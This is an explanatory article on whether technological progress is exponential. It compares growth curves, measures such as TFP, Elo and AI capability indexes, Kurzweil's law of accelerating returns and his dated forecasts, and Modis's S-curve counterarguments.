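# Is technological progress exponential, and what sets its pace?

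## What exponential growth is and how technological progress is measured

Technological progress is improvement in what people can make or do with a given amount of money, labour, energy or material. Economists, engineers and forecasters have long disagreed about how its pace changes over time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that technology improves exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. Critics answer that growth eventually slows, or that keeping a steady pace takes ever more research. Others think governments largely decide how fast technology improves.

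The disagreement matters for forecasts because forecasters have to choose a curve to extend, and the candidates soon diverge. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast in its yearly World Energy Outlook that additions of solar power would level off, but solar deployment kept growing at the same rate. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of extending an exponential for too long, since no exponential can run forever in a finite world.

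### The growth curves

In the formulas below, y is the level of some quantity, t is time, and the other letters are constants. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000.

| Growth | Formula | Time it takes to double | Look on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Grows longer and longer | Rises, then bends towards the horizontal |
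| Exponential | y = a · 2^(t/T) | Always T | Straight line |
| Superexponential (one example) | y = a · 2^((t/T)²) | Keeps shrinking | Bends upwards |
| Hyperbolic (a superexponential case) | y = c / (t₀ − t) | Shrinks towards zero as t₀ approaches | Bends upwards and turns vertical at t₀ |
| S-curve (logistic) | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Nearly constant at first, then lengthens until doubling stops | Nearly straight, then flat at the ceiling K |

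A quantity that starts at 1 and grows linearly, gaining 1 a year, reaches 21 after 20 years. If it instead grows exponentially, doubling every two years, it reaches 1,024. The difference is small at first. After four years the linear quantity is ahead, 5 to 4, and after six it is only just behind, 7 to 8. An S-curve that starts growing at almost the same rate as the exponential, but has a ceiling of 100, reaches about 7.5 after six years and about 91 after 20. This similarity is one reason people find S-curves hard to recognise early.

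In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. It grows at a speed proportional to the square of its size, whereas an exponential quantity grows at a speed proportional to its size. For example, the formula y = 21 / (21 − t), with t in years, also starts at 1. The first doubling takes 10.5 years, the second takes 5.25, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. At year 20 the quantity reaches 21, the same as in the linear example. The endless series of doublings adds up to exactly 21 years, so at year 21 the formula has no finite value.

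Mathematicians call the point where such a formula breaks down a singularity, and the word is now also used in speculation about runaway machine intelligence. The computer scientist Ed Felten doubted that the term fits. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy blog, he wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano objected in a comment that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Over the long run, that growth was superexponential, even though nobody expects growth rates to keep rising without limit.

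"Exponential" describes the shape of growth, not its speed. In Felten's example, a savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. The exact doubling time is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate per period. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation, so an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Transistor counts have grown much faster. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That 25-million-fold rise is between 24 and 25 doublings in fifty years, or one every 2.03 years. On a logarithmic axis, the counts lie close to a straight line, and the savings account's balance would form a straight line with a much gentler slope.

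### Measures of progress and their gaps

Transistors are easy to count, but few people want them for their own sake, so performance per unit of cost is a more useful measure. Artificial light has one of the longest records of this measure. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) reports that around the time of the American Revolution, a colonist had to work about five hours to buy as much candlelight as an American with compact fluorescent lamps could buy with under a second of work in 1992. The light that an hour of work could buy therefore grew at least 18,000-fold over some 216 years, doubling about every fifteen years on average.

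A series of this kind has to track a service that stays the same throughout, so it can't include inventions that let people do something new. It also doesn't measure how much the improvement is worth to people. In another Princeton CITP post, Felten argued that a roughly ten-billion-fold gain in computing power has not made anyone ten billion times happier, because people have to turn the power into things they care about, such as better health, and each further doubling seems to produce less of those.

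Economists who want one figure for a whole economy usually turn to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The method goes back to the economist Robert Solow in 1957. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, gives it as

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth),

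where the shares are the fractions of income that go to capital and to labour. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% with a share of one third, and labour by 1% with a share of two thirds. The inputs account for 2 percentage points, and TFP growth is the remaining 1%. If it stayed at 1% every year, TFP would be growing exponentially, with a doubling time of 70 years.

TFP is a remainder, so it includes the effect of anything the statisticians did not measure as an input. Solow interpreted it as technical change, but the Bureau also lists economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources to more productive uses among its sources. The formula also assumes that markets are perfectly competitive and that doubling all inputs doubles output. The Bureau leaves general government, households and nonprofit institutions serving households out of the measure because it has to estimate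 their output mostly from what their workers earn, and estimates made that way show little or no productivity growth even when productivity is rising.

The largest gap may be in the prices. Statisticians convert dollars of sales into quantities of goods by dividing by a price index, and traditional indexes handle new products badly. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, constructed a price index for light itself, reaching back to Babylonian times, and compared it with a traditional one. The traditional index overstated the growth of light's price, and so understated the growth of output, by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Light is an extreme case and a small part of the economy, but a flat TFP series is still weaker evidence of stalled technology than it looks, at least where products change greatly in kind.

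Counting inventions avoids the use of prices but requires deciding what counts as an invention. In 1949 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* listed the world's seven greatest inventions, including the control of fire, writing, the germ theory of disease and tinned food, but conceded that other people's lists were very different. Patents have an official rule for inclusion, but a doubling of patents may not mean that progress has doubled. A patent office records a new kind of bottle cap and a new kind of engine as one patent each, firms keep many inventions secret, and a change in patent law can change the count even if inventive activity stays the same.

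The usual measure of progress in software, especially AI, is a capability score. Developers run a program on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and report the share it gets right. That share cannot exceed 100%, so every benchmark curve eventually flattens, even if programs keep improving. Equal increases in the score also need not represent equal gains in capability. On *FrontierMath*, a collection of 300 hard mathematics problems, a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. That could reflect a broad advance in mathematical skill. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that it could also come from learning one technique that 60 similar problems happened to need.

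The research group Epoch AI tries to avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores by merging many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fits a statistical model in which a program's score on each benchmark follows an S-curve as its capability rises, and estimates benchmark difficulty and program capability together. It sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

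Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that the equal spacing comes from the assumed S-curve, not from anything in the programs. He grants that using another curve of the same general type would not change the broad picture. He objects more seriously to the assumption that one curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data still put the programs in order but no longer fix the distances between them. A program's place on the index also reflects only what benchmarks test, which developers can train for.

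### How the choice of unit changes the curve

Chess shows clearly how the choice of unit can change the shape of measured progress. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64% of the game points between them. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, traced chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average, in a roughly straight line, while the computing power they used grew exponentially, by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

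The reason is that the programs look ahead through possible moves, and with ten options at each turn, each extra turn takes ten times as much computing. Looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Weather forecasting shows a similar pattern. The US weather agency's computing power grew by 48% a year, and each tenfold increase cut the error of its three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

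So the history of computer chess is exponential in computing power and linear in Elo. Computing power is an input, but the result, playing strength, can also be linear or exponential, depending on the scale used to describe the same games. Larry Kaufman, who writes chess programs, noted in a forum thread, *The future of computer chess* (2024), that 400 Elo points represent a ten-to-one ratio of score, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in results. On that conversion, a gain of 37.6 points a year multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.24 each year, doubling them every 3.2 years.

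Kaufman also guessed that doubling a computer's speed nearly doubles the score ratio. The figures from Thompson and colleagues suggest a smaller gain, with each doubling of computing power associated with about 73 Elo points, or odds of roughly 1.5 to 1. Returns therefore diminish in both Elo and the score ratio, but far more steeply in Elo.

Felten had already replied to the same objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that the two scales make identical predictions, and that exponentiating any linear measure makes it exponential, while taking the logarithm of any exponential measure makes it linear. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's classes of player are evenly spaced, 200 points apart. Those are fair reasons to call Elo the customary unit, but weaker reasons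 to think that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in skill. Lewis's discussion of chess makes the odds scale look no safer, because the best programs no longer lose to humans. In terms of odds, that would make them infinitely better, and few players would describe the gap that way.

Changing the unit does not change the order of the programs or remove the ceiling on performance. On either scale, no program can improve on perfect play, which Felten, citing research by Ken Regan, put at around 3,600 Elo. Whether progress is exponential does depend on the unit, so a claim that it is exponential is incomplete without a unit and a reason for choosing it.

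Charts of AI progress have the same ambiguity. When Epoch launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The same models can therefore show linear growth on the index and exponential growth in time horizon over the same period.

### Frontier, diffusion and direction

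Even once a unit is chosen, "the pace of technology" can refer to the frontier, which is the best performance reached anywhere in the world, or to diffusion, which is the spread of an existing technology to more users and countries. The solar forecasts described above were about diffusion. They concerned how many panels people would install, and installations can double without any improvement in the best laboratory panel. A country's TFP reflects both, since a poor country can raise its productivity quickly by importing machinery invented decades earlier, without advancing the frontier. Diffusion can also lag behind the frontier. Lewis suggests that AI models may have become good enough to change how programmers work some time before products and habits caught up. If so, a sudden change in use need not mark a sudden change in capability.

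The remaining one is direction, meaning which problems researchers work on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and AI companies had concentrated their training. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks with tight limits on attempts and tools, showed no acceleration, although its record was short. Averaging all four would have hidden this difference.

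Governments can act separately on the diffusion of a technology, the speed of the frontier, and the direction of research. A subsidy for buyers of electric cars first affects diffusion, a grant for battery chemistry is meant to advance the frontier, and a ban on one line of research may move the same scientists to another without slowing them down. Evidence that a policy changed adoption in one country therefore does not by itself show that the policy changed how fast the frontier advances.

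## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that the frontier should move faster and faster without anyone directing it. The founder of companies that made character-recognition and speech-recognition software, he set out the law in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and then in a book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In both he complains that forecasters extend the current pace of change in a straight line, because any short stretch of an exponential looks straight. In 1990, for example, biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and sceptics expected the whole job to take a century or longer. The genome project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

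### Why progress should feed on itself

People use the best tools of one generation to make the next, so better tools shorten the wait for still better ones. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, when Kurzweil wrote *Kurzweil's Law*, a short statement of the argument for the website Edge, they were using computers that filled in many details of the next design. Kurzweil sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which also sped up once DNA kept a record of what worked.

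Money adds another feedback, because as a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, its makers earn more and spend more on improving it. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, and by 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year. Competition keeps the spending up. At Kurzweil's speech-recognition company, the previous version of a product sold for perhaps a quarter of the price of the current one, and the company couldn't give away the version before that. Kurzweil concludes that stopping the process would require abolishing capitalism.

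Kurzweil accepts that every technology runs into limits. Each method of solving a problem, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep a vacuum inside. By then transistors had a strong market in portable radios. As one method nears its limit, research money moves to the next, so the long exponential trend is made up of successive S-curves. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

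Critics compare exponential trends to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technology draws mainly on accumulated knowledge and human ingenuity, neither of which runs out in the same way, and that the limits of matter and energy are more than a century off. His reply answers the concern about an ultimate limit, but it doesn't show that a new method will always be ready when an existing one stops improving. The evidence for such continuity is the historical record, which in computing consists of four transitions from one method to the next.

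### The mathematics

The clearest derivation is in the 2005 book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

V = c₁W (computing power is proportional to knowledge)

dW/dt = c₂V (knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power)

Putting the first into the second gives

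dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

This is an ordinary exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (c₁c₂).

To get acceleration beyond that, Kurzweil adds the resources that society spends on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources as well as computing power:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.

The percentage growth rate is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution,

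W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)],

is a double exponential, a kind of superexponential growth that never reaches infinity at a finite date. The 2001 essay had printed a different result under the same name. It has t² in the exponent, so its doubling time shrinks, but more slowly.

Kurzweil's exponential result depends on the assumption that new knowledge arrives in strict proportion to existing knowledge. A more general form is dW/dt = kW^a, where W is the amount of knowledge. Growth is exponential if a = 1 and hyperbolic if a is above 1. If a is below 1, the doubling time keeps lengthening, and at a = ½ knowledge eventually grows only with the square of time. Kurzweil tries values above 1 but none below it. He rejects the values above 1 because they imply infinite knowledge, which he finds hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

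Kurzweil says his assumptions are conservative because innovations multiply each other's effects. A better circuit, better wiring and a better processor design each make a computer faster by some multiple. This is a good reason to think that V might rise more than proportionally with W. But how much knowledge improves computers is a separate question from whether each new piece of knowledge is harder to find than the last, as economists who report falling research productivity believe. An exponential record doesn't settle that question either, because exponentially growing resources would produce one even if knowledge did nothing to speed its own growth.

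### Forty-nine machines, and what came after

For evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic chart the points curved upwards. He read a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. He then fitted a double exponential to them. If S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000,

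log₁₀ S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

This formula implies a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023. Later data can therefore test its prediction that computing would keep getting cheaper at an ever faster rate.

Computing did keep getting cheaper. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, which equals one doubling every sixteen months. The fitted formula implies a gain of about 220,000-fold over the same period. The book also puts the gain since 1959 at 1.6 trillion-fold, so the average doubling time from 1959 to 2005 was about twenty months. His newer figures therefore show growth speeding up somewhat, but much less than the formula implies. He now describes the points from 1939 to 2023 as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic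 scale, which means exponential rather than double exponential growth.

Other measurements show even slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use, released between 2006 and 2021. Their calculations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Among the chips that offered the most performance per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. In a later Epoch AI series on the AI chips that customers bought from 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose 49% a year, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Three years is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose almost not at all until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips from the chipmaker Nvidia.

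| Series | Period | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 49 machines | 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| The same | 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| The same | Around 2001 | 1 year |
| Kurzweil, best machines | 2005–2023 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Part of the gap between Kurzweil and Epoch probably comes from what they compare. Epoch's older series compares GPUs with one another at one numerical precision, while Kurzweil uses the best machine of any kind, so he can switch to a new design when it overtakes the old one. He would defend that choice, since his argument is about the succession of designs. Even so, none of the series since 2001 has a doubling time as short as the one year he had already read from his chart in 2001.

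The formula is also hard to reconcile with how fast spending on computing has grown. In Kurzweil's equations, the growth rate of computing per dollar rises in proportion to the resources N. On the fitted curve, that rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, so N should have grown by about 1.2% a year. Spending on computing grew far faster. Between early 2023 and late 2025, quarterly spending on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. If resources had as strong an effect as they do in the equations, the doubling time would have fallen to days or hours long ago. More money may well speed up progress, but evidently with steeply diminishing returns.

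### The dated forecasts

Kurzweil estimated the computing capacity of a human brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he lowered the figure to 10¹⁶. Both times he predicted that $1,000 would buy one brain's capacity around 2023, that one cent would buy it around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy the capacity of all human brains combined around 2049.

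In early 2023, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 3.5 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly 300 times fewer than the lower of Kurzweil's two targets for that year, 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By the end of 2025 the figure was still more than 100 times too low. Epoch AI measures chips in bit-operations, counting one operation on a 16-bit number as 16. On the most generous reading, which treats every bit-operation as a full calculation, the 2023 figure is still about 18 times too low. These prices exclude the rest of the computer, and adjusting for inflation since 2001 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. If growth continued at 49% a year, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations per second in the late 2030s, about fourteen years late.

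His other forecasts require a similar acceleration. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared the IBM 7094 he had shared as a student, which took up half a building, with the computer in a mobile phone. He estimated that computing per dollar had increased a billionfold and expected it to do so again within 25 years. That requires a doubling every ten months. If computing per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, it would increase about 27,000-fold over 25 years.

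Kurzweil argued in 2001 that even if his estimate of the brain's computing capacity was wrong by orders of magnitude, his dates would move by only a few years, since a 100-fold increase in computing per dollar would take about six years. This defence depends on computing per dollar doubling every year, a trend that fell short. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, the same increase takes eleven years, and at 2.46 years it takes sixteen.

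By 2024 Kurzweil was pointing to outcomes instead, writing, "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for people merging with vastly more capable machines, which he expects around 2045, and does not expect any growth rate to become infinite. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached that date and finds that he relied largely on extrapolating hardware progress, combined with a guess about how much computation would disrupt society. As one step, he projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, but on the 2023–2025 trend it would buy about a hundredth of that. Slower hardware progress should therefore push the date back, unless something else makes up for it.

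Kurzweil's forecasts about AI have held up better than his forecasts about prices, and heavy spending may explain why. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and can't tell which is which. By his account, a 2018 survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029. AI developers could spend billions of dollars on computing instead of waiting until $1,000 bought a brain's worth. Kurzweil's feedback from money, in which progress attracts investment that speeds further progress, predicts such a rush of investment.

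His overall score is harder to judge. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed all 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in a 1999 book. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites another of his self-assessments, in which he marked 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct", and calls scoring them a "difficult and contentious exercise". Scoring is difficult partly because many of the predictions are not independent. A discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil* on the forum LessWrong points out that a forecaster can turn one bet on Moore's law into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, which then mostly come true or fail together.

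Timing also makes Kurzweil's predictions hard to score. According to the MIT Alumni Association, he predicted that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and surroundings and images would be written directly onto the retina. He added that most of these trends would not mature until 2029. Because of that qualification, a prototype can count as confirming a prediction, and the prediction need not count as wrong just because nobody used the product in 2010.

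### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil extends the law from computing to technology as a whole, and this is where his best-known number comes from. The twenty-first century, he wrote in 2001, will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The calculation starts from his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, and the opening decade holds 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the next one 40, and the last one 10,240:

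10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This is too generous, because the rate reaches its end value only when the decade is over. If the rate rises continuously, the total is

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

The same shortcut explains his claim that a century's worth of progress will fit into 25 years. Counting each decade at its end rate gives 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress in that time, but with continuous growth it would take about 30 years. Neither correction matters as much as the premise that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings make a factor of 1,024, so anyone who accepts the premise must also accept that this century will see about a thousand times as much change as the last.

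The premise is much harder to check than the price of computing, because Kurzweil defines the rate of progress as the rate of paradigm shifts, which have no agreed unit. His examples also mix how fast technologies are invented with how fast they spread. He notes that a thousand years ago an innovation on the scale of the printing press took about a century to spread, while the World Wide Web reached a quarter of the people in advanced countries within a decade. This comparison is evidence only of faster spread.

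To show the acceleration over a longer span, Kurzweil charted milestones from the origin of life to the Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

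However, people remember recent events in more detail, and this alone could produce the line. Someone who named one event from each of 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago would get gaps of 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years. Those points form a straight line whatever the true pace of events. A historian writing in 2005 lists the personal computer and the Web separately, but might well treat two equally large steps in stone toolmaking as one.

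Kurzweil answers that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the same trend appeared as a thicker line. The physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks that such growth ends in an S-curve, had grouped the events on these lists into 28 clusters, and those followed the line too. This rules out the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to fit his trend. But it can't remove a bias that all the compilers share, and they were all looking back from roughly the same date.

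The chart would have another problem even if every list were perfect. At both ends of the line, the gap to the next event is about half of the time left until the present. When gaps shrink in proportion to the time left, growth is hyperbolic, not exponential or double exponential, and the pace becomes infinite at the date from which the chart counts back. Kurzweil's own mathematics rules out an infinite pace. The date is also an artefact of when he drew the chart. A chart made in 1900 by the same method, with the same slope, would have put infinite progress in 1900.

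## The view that exponential growth ends in an S-curve

Theodore Modis collected the milestone lists behind Kurzweil's chart, but he thinks they point to a slowdown. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from a rule that biologists apply to rabbits in a fenced field. The population grows in proportion to its present size and also to the share of the field's capacity that is still free:

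dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the size so far, M is the ceiling, and α is the initial growth rate. While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of M, then slows toward zero, which produces the S-curve. Modis holds that all natural growth follows this pattern, so any exponential in the record is the early part of an S-curve.

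Modis's earlier article, *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), gives two conditions for using the curve: something that can multiply, and competition for a limited resource. An epidemic meets both. Modis and Kurzweil disagree about whether technology as a whole meets the second, since Kurzweil thinks that knowledge, unlike a resource such as grass, does not run out.

### How much growth is left

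Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which it seems to take off. Modis objects that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent take-off moves when the chart's vertical scale changes. He instead defines the knee as the moment when growth that looks exponential begins to have a serious impact on society. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he argues that a process reaches this moment when it is between 10% and 13% of the way to its ceiling.

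The upper limit comes from the mathematics. When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is higher than the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which Modis thinks is hard to overlook. For the lower limit, he compares growth to that of a tree. Rabbits can still eat a seedling that is below a tenth of its final height, and he thinks a process at that stage can't matter much to society. Anything that looks explosive today can therefore grow only another seven to ten times.

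His real cases give a wider range, and its upper limit fell between 2006 and 2012. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) used US oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, and put the remaining factor at up to 30. In 2012 he used the same three cases and put it at 14 or less. For transistors he relied on forecasts by Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, which meant at most five more doublings in 2006 and three in 2012.

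Chips have since passed both limits. On the long-run trend in Our World in Data's counts, a microprocessor had about 360 million transistors in 2006 and 2.8 billion in 2012. Five doublings from the 2006 figure give about 11 billion, and three from the 2012 figure give about 22 billion. The count for 2021 was 58.2 billion. The comparison is rough because Modis tracked only Intel's chips.

The seedling argument is weaker still. Modis dates one of his milestones, the Internet, to 1995, and on the same trend transistor counts rose about 7,000-fold between then and 2021. So chips were already transforming society when they had around 0.014% as many transistors as they had by 2021. A technology's impact depends on what people can do with it now, which doesn't limit how much it can improve.

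### Did change peak around 1990?

Modis's date for the peak comes from his 28 milestones, which run from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumes that all 28 are equally important. The change that each one brings is then

ΔC = I / ΔT,

where I is the common importance and ΔT is the wait for the next milestone. A milestone that another follows after 50 years brought twice as much change as one with a wait of 100. Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve to these values, using the milestone's number in place of the calendar year. The curve peaked in the 1990s, and a later update puts 1990 at 50.1% of the whole S-curve.

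The bell curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. An exponential fitted to the same values put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon afterwards. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, pointed out that none of those five had occurred, which supported his bell curve. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years before the bell curve's date and fourteen years after the exponential's first date. The curve's new peak lies about three quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, and he expects the next milestone around 2050.

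The bell curve came closer than the exponential, but the decline it predicts has not appeared yet. In Modis's list, the waits between milestones since the Renaissance are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, and the arrival of AI adds a wait of 28, so each wait is shorter than the one before. The first longer wait can only come after AI, and nobody can measure it until another milestone arrives. Modis says the predicted decline follows directly from his choice of a logistic curve.

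The data are also less reliable than the curve suggests. Modis says that he added the dates to one of his original lists himself and that another list consisted of his own guesses. For the 2025 version, he used a list that ChatGPT produced and he checked. He also accuses Kurzweil of counting an average of the other lists as one of his fifteen "independent" sources.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

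A quantity that starts at 1, at first doubles every two years, and has a ceiling K follows

y = K / (1 + (K − 1) · 2^(−t/2)),

with t in years. The table compares three ceilings with a pure exponential.

| Ceiling | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 506 | 970 |
| 10,000 | 31.9 | 929 | 7,662 |
| 100,000 | 32.0 | 1,014 | 24,681 |
| None | 32.0 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

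After ten years, raising the ceiling a hundredfold changes the value by only 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. After twenty years, the curve with the lowest ceiling is at about half the exponential's value and its bend is easy to see, but by then it has already reached half its ceiling.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the problem by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the error in the fitted ceiling was below 20% with 90% confidence. The error grows quickly when the data cover less of the curve. Modis gives an error of up to ±75% for a curve that is only 23% complete.

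His example for the 23% case was world population since the time of Christ, but his figures are inconsistent. He reports a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, and the six billion alive in 2000 were about a third of 1% of that. If they were 23% of the ceiling, it would be about 26 billion. Both ceilings are far above the 9 billion he had obtained from twentieth-century data.

The 20% rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster who does not know the ceiling can't know whether the data cover half of the curve. And simulations of this kind measure the effect of noisy data, whereas the ceiling of a real process may move. The US population is a good test of the rule. According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*, the statisticians Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve matched the data remarkably well and gave a ceiling of about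 200 million. The 1910 population of 92 million was nearly half of that, so by the rule the true limit should have been below about 240 million. The country passed 200 million in 1968 and had 281 million people in 2000.

More data did not improve the estimated ceiling at first. A refit in 1940 lowered it to about 180 million, according to Seattle Central College's *About United States Population, 1790-1940*. Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*, which fits the censuses up to 2000, gives 442.5 million. Yet when the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst used the logistic curve in 1840 to forecast the US population a century ahead, his error was less than 1%, according to the Mathematical Association of America. So a fitted S-curve can predict the next stretch of growth accurately and still have the wrong ceiling.

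Fitted S-curves also tend to have ceilings that are too low. Modis, who estimates that he has made at least 15,000 such fits, warned in 2007 that fitting programs have this bias and that noisy data make it worse. He tries to correct for it by choosing the highest of several fits. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

### Stacked S-curves

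Kurzweil answers that successive S-curves add up to one long exponential. In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, he objects that Modis should have measured computing per dollar instead of Internet users and transistors per chip. He argues that the number of Internet users must level off because the population is limited, and that transistors per chip apply to only one method of computing.

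Suppose the technology with a ceiling of 1,000 in the table has a rival. The rival starts ten times worse, also doubles every two years, and has a ceiling of a million. People use whichever is better. The best available performance is then 31 after ten years, 506 after twenty, about 3,270 after thirty and about 94,900 after forty. Growth slows from 31-fold in the first decade to between six- and sevenfold in the third, then recovers to 29-fold in the fourth. On a logarithmic chart this would look like a straight line with a dent. Growth recovers only because the rival had been improving long before it overtook the first technology.

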